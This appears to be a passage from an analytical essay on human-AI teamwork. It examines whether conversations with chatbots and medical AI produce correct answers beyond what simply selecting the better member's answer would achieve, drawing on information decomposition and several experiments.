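Information is *unique* if only one source provides it, *redundant* if either source alone provides it, and *synergistic* if it becomes available only when both sources are known. All of the information in the matching-bits task is synergistic.

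Riedl and Weidmann analyzed 3,038 conversations from the chatbot experiment in which the person had first answered the same question alone. They measured how much information two sources gave about whether the final answer was right. The sources were whether the person's first answer was right and whether the AI usually got the question right in the few-shot format. Some of the information was synergistic, and the synergistic share was larger on harder questions. None of the information was unique to the AI.

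Synergy has a different meaning here because the outcome is the team's success, not the correct answer to the question. The table shows the decomposition for five imaginary teams whose members are each right half the time, with unrelated errors. The unique human information is zero in every row.

| What the team does | Team right | Redundant | Unique to the AI | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
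| Always gives the AI's answer | 50% | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Tosses a coin to choose between the two answers | 50% | 0.19 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Is right whenever either member is | 75% | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Does the same and also solves half the cases both got wrong | 87.5% | 0.14 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Is always right | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Perfect selection, in the third row, has the most synergistic information, although it never produces a new answer. A team that also solves some of the remaining cases has less, because its success depends less on whether its members were right beforehand. A team that solves everything has none, because its success can be predicted without knowing anything about its members. Even choosing by coin toss produces synergistic information, but it doesn't make the team more accurate than its members.

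Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that both selection and blind choice can create synergy of this kind. To test for blind choice, they looked at 1,395 conversations in which only the person's first answer or only the AI was right. They added the share of correct first answers that people kept to the share of the AI's correct answers that people adopted. Someone who keeps 70% of their own answers regardless of who is right would get 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. The actual sum was 1.47 and stayed well above 1 after a cautious allowance for errors in classifying the AI as right or wrong. This is good evidence that people chose with some discernment. As Riedl and Weidmann note, it leaves open whether people also gained on questions that both they and the AI had got wrong.

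The decomposition is evidence against pure copying, which would make the AI's information unique, as in the top row. But if the few-shot score doesn't accurately reflect what the chatbot wrote in the conversation, the decomposition will miss some copying. It also can't rule out selection, so it can't show on its own that the conversations produced new correct answers.

Riedl and Rosas argue by elimination that because the AI can contribute no unique information on questions it cannot solve, any improvement on those questions must come from somewhere else. This works only if the AI also could not solve them when people talked to it. If GPT-4o fails a calculation in the few-shot format but gets it right in most conversations, its recorded score is still "wrong" for every participant. Because that score never varies, it provides no information about who succeeded, even if everyone who succeeded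 copied GPT-4o's answer.

Riedl and Rosas also discuss the possibility that the AI merely brings out something the person already knew. They count this as synergy by definition, because the knowledge affects the answer only when the person and the AI are together. This is reasonable, and such a case would count as interaction in the sense used here. For example, a chatbot whose own solution is wrong might mention a formula that reminds a student how to solve the problem. If the student had also started with a wrong answer, the correct answer would be new. However, it is hard to show that this happened, and how often.

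### When conversation changes the AI's answer

Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the conversations. Participants asked the AI the question more or less as written and submitted its answer in only 34% of them. The other conversations differed in ways that could help or harm.

They examined questions that a participant answered correctly after a conversation with the AI, but that the AI alone got right in fewer than 10% of 50 free-text attempts. In 49% of these cases with GPT-4o and 43% with Llama, the AI had given the right answer during the conversation. Participants may have made this possible through their prompts, for example by asking about one part of the question at a time. In about 10% of the cases, the AI began with a wrong answer or no clear answer and later gave the right one.

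This definition of failure is much stricter than the few-shot threshold, and these conversations are promising places to look for new correct answers. But the percentages describe only the successes, so we can't use them to work out how often a conversation led to a correct answer on a question that the AI fails. An AI that is right 5% of the time will also produce some of these successes by chance. Where the AI never gave the right answer, the participant may have already known it, which would make the result a selection, or may have guessed it from four options.

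The experiment's data allow a better count. In half of the experiment, participants answered alone first, and the AI's 50 free-text attempts show how often it solves each question without them. A researcher could count the correct final answers on questions that the participant first got wrong and the AI almost always gets wrong, then compare that number with what guessing and repeated attempts would produce. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Riedl and Weidmann report this count.

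Conversation also led to errors on questions that the AI always got right alone. Chang and colleagues found more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o. The AI gave the correct answer in only 36% of them, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. Participants had often asked a related but different question, or left out information needed to solve a mathematical problem. In these cases the conversation prevented the AI from giving its correct answer, so the team could not have selected it.

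### Medical students and GPT-4 Turbo

*Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the needed comparison because it includes a first answer from both the student and the AI for each question analysed. Medical students in Israel answered 50 four-option questions on paediatrics, discussed questions of their choice with GPT-4 Turbo, and answered again. The AI also answered before and after each discussion. The analysis covers 30 students and about 560 discussions.

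On the questions they discussed, the better member of each pair, usually the AI, improved from 76.8% to 82.7%, and the weaker member improved from 52.6% to 81.5%. The pairs therefore did better than the better member had done alone.

Sheffer and colleagues also calculated what selection could have achieved without discussion. Their rule adopts the partner's answer whenever the better member reports a level of confidence at which the partner is right more often. When the better member's confidence was low, for example, that member was right 24.5% of the time and the partner 67.0%. The rule would have raised accuracy by 8.0 points, or 10.7 if it used both members' confidence, compared with 5.9 points from the discussions. The estimates for the rule are somewhat optimistic because the researchers fitted it to the same answers they tested it on. Even so, selection by confidence is enough to account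 for a gain of 5.9 points.

Perfect selection would have done better still. The students were right on 53.7% of the discussed questions at first and the AI on 75.3%, and their answers differed on 63.9%. They can both have been right only where they agreed, on at most 36.1% of the questions. At least one of them was therefore right on about 93% or more:

53.7% + 75.3% − 36.1% = 92.9%

The pairs ended about ten points below that. The same figures imply that both members were wrong at first in at most about 40 discussions, so the experiment had little room for correct answers that neither member started with. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation can help by pooling partial knowledge when neither party starts out correct, but their measure excludes such gains.

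The gains are harder to interpret because students chose what to discuss, and they tended to pick questions on which they had been less confident and less accurate. On 774 other occasions, they saw the AI's answer without really discussing it, and their accuracy rose from 76.7% to 90.8%, about the same as the AI's 90.1%. Students could gain this much just by reading the answer, but these questions were easier, so the figures don't show that discussion was less useful.

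The experiment also had no group of students who reconsidered the questions alone. A separate experiment by Sheffer and colleagues, which gave medical students two-option questions, included such a group. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 85.2% among students who discussed the questions in groups of three, but only from 76.6% to 77.3% among those who answered again alone. Reconsidering alone added little in that experiment, so it is less likely to explain most of the gain with the AI.

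Some of the published conversations show similar exchanges ending differently. In one, the AI was wrong and unsure, the student gave it a rule about prescribing for children, and the AI switched to the correct answer. In another, the student was right and the AI was wrong but fully confident, and the student gave up the correct answer and became more confident in the wrong one.

### Conversations about patients

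As of December 2026, no study of human-AI dialogue in diagnosis, forecasting or research appears to have published a count of cases in which the person and the AI both started out wrong and reached the right answer through conversation. Most of the medical trials test whether doctors improve with an AI, which doesn't require such a count.

Two medical trials give little reason to expect gains beyond selection. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than physicians without it, but did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tested the AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but the combination did not prove better than the AI alone. These trials do not rule out new answers from collaboration, because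 a team can find some and still do worse than the AI alone.

One experiment collected diagnoses in the order needed to count new correct answers, meaning those reached when the person and the AI were both wrong at first. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made their own diagnoses, then reviewed an AI agent's suggestions and diagnosed again. The analysis tracks how often the agent corrected or misled them, but it does not separate corrections in which the specialist adopted the agent's diagnosis from those in which the agent was also wrong.

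Using newer models does not solve the problem if a study does not collect independent answers. In April 2026, the physician study in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) gave 101 doctors a chat interface to GPT-5.4. Each doctor worked on six different cases: two with conventional resources, two with the chatbot and two with any tool they liked. This design is sensible for comparing the three conditions, but no doctor answered the same case both alone and with the AI.
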